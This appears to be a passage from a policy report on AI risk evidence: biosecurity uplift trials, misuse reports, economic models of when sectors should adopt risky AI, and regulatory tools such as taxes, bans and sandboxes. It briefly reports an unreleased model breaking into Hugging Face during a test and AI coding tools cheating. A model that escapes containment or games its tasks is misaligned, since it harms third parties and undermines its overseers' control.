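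Newer evidence suggests that models have become more capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. A novice might still fail to follow that guidance, and nobody has published a trial as large as Active Site's using models from late 2026. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026.

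The forecasters did think such trials were relevant to the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. If a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the estimate would be 0.7%. These are guesses about a rare event, but they suggest that even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double their initial estimate.

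### Learning from wider scientific use

The largest gap in the evidence concerns trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Developers could give more laboratories access to their strongest models to see what such people achieve.

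Scientific use has already revealed some abilities. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism. Scientists have also used AI to design new viruses, and research is moving faster than regulation (Pappas, *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses*, August 2026). In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that governments should build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

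Academic biologists want to publish, so their discoveries are far more visible than a trading firm's. But an experiment by experts doesn't show what a less skilled person could do, and a paper that reveals a dangerous ability may also help others acquire it.

Developers can learn from use who wants help and with what, which they cannot learn from tests. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. It also published five cases that were more troubling. In one, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for pox virus research, which took about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters allowed the work, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

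Andrew Weber, a biosecurity specialist who reviewed the report before publication, called these cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm, and did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. If a specialist and the company disagree about detailed records, outsiders with only adoption figures are unlikely to be able to tell whether users intend harm.

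Wider access would also give the ability to more people who might misuse it. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities is through programmes that check who users are and record what they do.

Such a programme could also produce better evidence than ordinary sales do. A developer could give approved laboratories access in random order and compare how those with access and those still waiting perform on harmless projects that need skills similar to those used in dangerous work. This would measure how much AI helps trained scientists while limiting who gets it, but it would not cover novices or people running downloaded models.

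## Holding back the riskiest sectors: two economic models

Firms adopt AI first in the sectors where it is profitable, which may not be the sectors where a hidden danger would do the least harm. A government could try to change the order by keeping AI out of the riskiest sectors until people know more about it. Two economic models differ on when such a delay would help, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of the danger.

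### A model in which people learn by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has discovered. If it does, a "disaster" will reveal them at some unknown date, and every sector still using the technology will then suffer damage each year. Most sectors would want to go back to the old technology, but some could not. For example, schools that relied on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after learning that the chatbots harmed students.

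Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened so far. If one is coming, it arrives at rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Bayes' rule then gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. With λ at 0.05, the odds of a disaster, μ/(1 − μ), fall by about 5% a year.

A planner who wants the most output, after subtracting damage, should let a sector adopt if its damage δ is below a threshold L:

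L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − g_O)]

- δ is the sector's yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality.
- α is the sector's yearly output with the new technology, also per unit of quality.
- q is the logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's.
- g_N and g_O are the yearly growth rates of the new and old technologies.
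- ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value output a year later.
- η is the chance that a sector using the new technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back.

The threshold rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one, because the gains from using it are larger. It also rises as μ falls, because a sector is less likely to get stuck with a harmful technology.

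### Forty years to full adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the two technologies start out equally good, but the old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, the average wait is 20 years. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. Since α is 1, damage can be measured in multiples of a sector's output with the new technology, and these multiples are spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 5.

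After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8.4%. The chance that a disaster strikes in the next year and leaves a given sector stuck is 0.084 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.21%. A sector gains 0.113 of a year's output each year by using the new technology. If its damage would be 1, it would lose about 44 years' output by getting stuck. That makes its expected loss 0.093 a year, which is less than the gain, so it should adopt. A sector whose damage would be 2 should wait, because it would lose about 116 years' output, for an expected loss of 0.244 a year. The threshold is a damage of 1.13, and only 3.3% of sectors are below it.

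The table repeats the calculation for other years and for a new technology that improves by 3.8% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Threshold at 2.6% growth | Best share of sectors at 2.6% growth | Best share at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0.59 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 1.13 | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 2.16 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 4.10 | 78% | 30% |
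| 50 | 2.0% | 7.70 | 100% | 58% |

At 2.6% growth, the first sector should adopt after about 18 years and the last after about 43. These dates depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur. If it would take two years on average, a decade without one would be much more reassuring, and every sector should adopt within 12 years.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

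From about year 22, the best share of sectors using the technology is lower for the technology that improves faster, because the damage grows with the technology's quality. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at one year's output and recurs every year, growing at 2.6%, has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or 71 years' output. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 500 years' output. Faster growth also puts most of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. In the early years, the faster technology's larger lead over the old one outweighs these effects.

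The result holds only if the damage is large and grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress calls for more adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, or would stay fixed as the technology improves. The damage from hacking seems likely to grow, since a better model can break into better-defended networks, but misread medical scans should become rarer.

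The model also doesn't apply to an economy transformed by AI. It requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, but Christiano's four-year doubling of world output implies growth of about 19% a year.

### When the market gets the order wrong

A firm deciding whether to adopt considers only the damage it would suffer itself, γ, which may be much less than the damage to society, δ. It adopts when γ is below the threshold, so it adopts too early. In one of the paper's examples, γ is the square root of δ. At 2.6% growth, 7% of sectors would then use the new technology after 20 years and 92% after 30, while the shares that are best for society are 3.3% and 29%.

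The sectors in that example still adopt in the right order. The order can be wrong if the firms that would do society the most harm would bear little of it themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest social media as an example, because AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The damages below are invented, and the dates come from applying the model's threshold to them at 2.6% growth.

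| Sector | Damage to society | Damage to the firm | Firm adopts | Best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 4 | 1.1 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
| Hospitals | 2 | 2 | Year 29 | Year 29 |

The hospital adopts on time because it would bear all the damage, perhaps through lawsuits. The platform adopts 20 years too early, before the hospital does.

### A model in which people learn by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harmful uses at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt it. A disaster would reveal those uses on the same date even if no sector used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

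Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using AI. His model, which Gans's January 2024 draft sets out in full, has two periods. A planner chooses the share of the economy, x, that adopts AI in the first. Adoption by the whole economy brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability that AI is harmful is again μ. If it is, the chance of finding out during the first period equals x, so nobody learns anything without adoption and full adoption settles the question. If the first period passes without a sign of harm, the probability falls to

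μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Suppose that b is 1, d is 4 and μ is 27%. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.27 × 4, or −0.08, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt. But if the planner can reverse adoption, there is a 73% chance of learning that AI is harmless and enjoying the benefit again in the second period. With a weight β of 0.9 on that period, this is worth 0.66, far more than the expected loss. In general, full adoption is worthwhile if

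μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

which is 39% here, compared with 25% when nobody can learn. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which people can discover harms without anyone adopting the technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The next table uses the same numbers to compare an optimist, who would adopt even without learning, with a pessimist, who would not. Lab learning is assumed to have a 50% chance of finding a harm if one exists.

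| How people learn | Can adoption be reversed? | Best first-period adoption if μ is 20% | If μ is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 69% | 45% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Learning by use makes the pessimist more willing to adopt, even when adoption is permanent. Learning in the lab never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner, and it makes the optimist wait if adoption is permanent. Gans therefore argues that a pause isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because it may also delay the discovery of harms.

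This argument works best for harms that people can survive and repair. In the economic model, reversing adoption stops the damage. But if someone has made a virus with an AI model's help, nobody can recall the virus, even if companies stop using the AI model overnight.

### How the two assumptions fare

In software, each assumption fits a different kind of danger. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits through lab learning, although that learning came from deliberate tests, not simply from the passage of time. Programmers learned a lot about cheating through ordinary work, as Gans would predict. In medicine, too, researchers found the failures of Epic's sepsis model by studying its use in a hospital.

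Trading is a problem for both models because they assume that the public will notice a harm once it is discovered. Suppose that full adoption in Gans's model revealed a harm with the probabilities from the first section's illustration, 80% for an open sector and 15% for a secretive one, rather than with certainty. The planner should then adopt only if μ was below 35% for the open sector or 26% for the secretive one, which is barely above the 25% that applies with no learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 30 quiet years reduce the chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to 5%. If outsiders would hear of only 15% of disasters, the same 30 years would reduce it only to 18%.

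Neither assumption fits unreleased models well. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a developer's own test, so how much people could learn and whether another company was harmed did not depend on the share of sectors using AI.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. People learn both as a technology spreads and as time passes, and what they learn in one way can change the meaning of what they learned in the other. Some side effects appear only when many people have used a technology for a long time. The combined model is more realistic, but a government would still need to know how much it could learn about a particular danger from wider use and how much from the passage of time.

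### Taxing risky sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could achieve the best adoption dates by taxing each sector's use of the new technology. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ) / (ρ − g_N) × Q_N

where Q_N is the new technology's quality. For the invented social media platform, the tax would be about 44% of its output in year 20 and 17% in year 40, when it should adopt. The hospital would pay nothing.

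To set such taxes, the government would have to estimate the damage in every sector from a disaster that hasn't happened. A single tax rate for all sectors would be simpler, but the platform would always adopt before the hospital because it would still have less to lose from adopting.

Another problem, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), is that developers may honestly believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. Suppose a developer would have to pay for any harm it caused, and a new product might do $1 billion of damage. If the regulator puts the chance of that at 10% and the developer at 1%, the regulator expects $100 million of harm and the developer expects $10 million. The developer would release the product if it were worth $50 million to it, although the regulator expects twice that much harm. The regulator could correct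 for this with a tax if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the tax. Liability also deters a company less if the damage could exceed what it can pay.

### Temporary bans

Acemoglu and Lensman alternatively suggest banning the new technology until a set date in sectors whose potential damage is above a cut-off, and leaving the others free to choose. In the invented example, banning it on social media platforms until year 40 would lead both sectors to adopt at the right dates. Unlike a uniform tax, a ban can change the order in which sectors adopt. It also requires less information than separate taxes for each sector, because the government only needs to know which sectors are above the cut-off.

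But the ranking depends on which danger is considered. Hospitals might come near the top of a list based on harm to patients, and power companies near the top of one based on hacking. A ban also works only on those who obey it, so it could stop hospitals from using a model to find flaws in their own networks without stopping criminals from using it to attack them. And if people can discover a sector's harms only by using AI there, as with the sepsis model, a complete ban would keep them from learning when the ban could safely end.

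The European Union's AI Act, an early version of which Acemoglu and Lensman cite, is the closest large example of such a policy. It bans only a few practices and mostly sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a law published in July postponed many of these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. High-risk systems built into products have until August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Until then, firms can adopt high-risk systems without meeting the postponed requirements.

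### Small trials that can be reversed

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, the regulator lets a developer release a low-risk product at once but requires a limited trial of a riskier one, then approves or withdraws it based on the results. This approach works even if the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is.

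Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^a, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and a is below 1. If a is 0.5, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of producing information, and one with 25% of κ has a 50% chance. The first users raise the probability the most, which is a good reason to start small. But the regulator must be able to withdraw the product. If release is permanent, they find that the regulator should simply allow or forbid it.

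Regulators already run many such trials, which they call regulatory sandboxes. Acemoglu and Lensman use that term differently, for their temporary ban. More than 50 regulators have set up sandboxes for financial products since 2015. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported that 37% of applications to its innovation services this year involved AI, up from 31% in 2025 (*What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services*, FCA, 2026). In Hong Kong, 30 financial institutions are due to test 36 uses of AI (*Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*, Cheng, 2026).

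Trials can be slow compared with AI progress. The second phase of the British medicines regulator's AI trials took 13 months, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sevenfold in that time. The delay matters more for a general-purpose model that its developer keeps replacing than for a medical device whose software stays the same. Small trials are also poor at finding rare disasters, because 1,000 tasks without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.

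*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can pay for a small pilot now and put off the full investment until better AI is available. A firm might therefore move cautiously even without regulation. But its pilot would mainly show whether AI was profitable for the firm, and nobody would be looking for harm to other people.

Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the regulator limit how far a technology may expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. Of the policies they compare, this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much harm it is willing to ignore. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the limit later. A firm with private evidence of danger could still expand more slowly than the limit allows.

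### Development inside AI companies

None of these sector restrictions would directly slow AI development. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. A ban reduces the number of sectors that would be stuck with a harmful technology after a disaster, which is valuable if the danger is that hospitals or power grids come to depend on AI. But a ban would not stop someone from stealing an unreleased model, or prevent that model from breaking into another company during a test.

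A ban could slow development indirectly by reducing developers' revenue, but only if it covered their main customers. Much of Anthropic's recent growth came from coding agents, so keeping AI out of hospitals would barely reduce its revenue. Restricting programmers' use of AI would have more effect, but governments would be giving up a very valuable use of the technology. Programming also looks fairly safe if they consider only the damage done by faulty software.

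They could instead treat AI research as a sector of its own. In the model's terms, it could do very large damage to society, while the developer's losses are limited to what the company can lose. In the market, such a sector adopts AI first, though it might be best for it to adopt last. A temporary ban would then mean limiting how developers use their own models for research, which existing disclosure laws don't do. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could apply to development as well as deployment, but a regulator would need to know how capable the internal models were and how the company was using them.

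Governments would also have to decide when to slow down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can set aside a fixed period for safety research, either now or after building stronger models. If the research is equally productive at any time and its results remain useful for later models, the developer should do it now. Waiting is better only if stronger models would make the research more productive and early results would go out of date. Even then, the developer accepts more risk in the meantime.

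A complete ban on internal use would also stop tests like those that revealed what Mythos Preview could do. A partial limit could still allow testing, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that tests need containment too. Regulators would therefore have to inspect how developers isolate and monitor models during testing, as well as restrict other internal uses.
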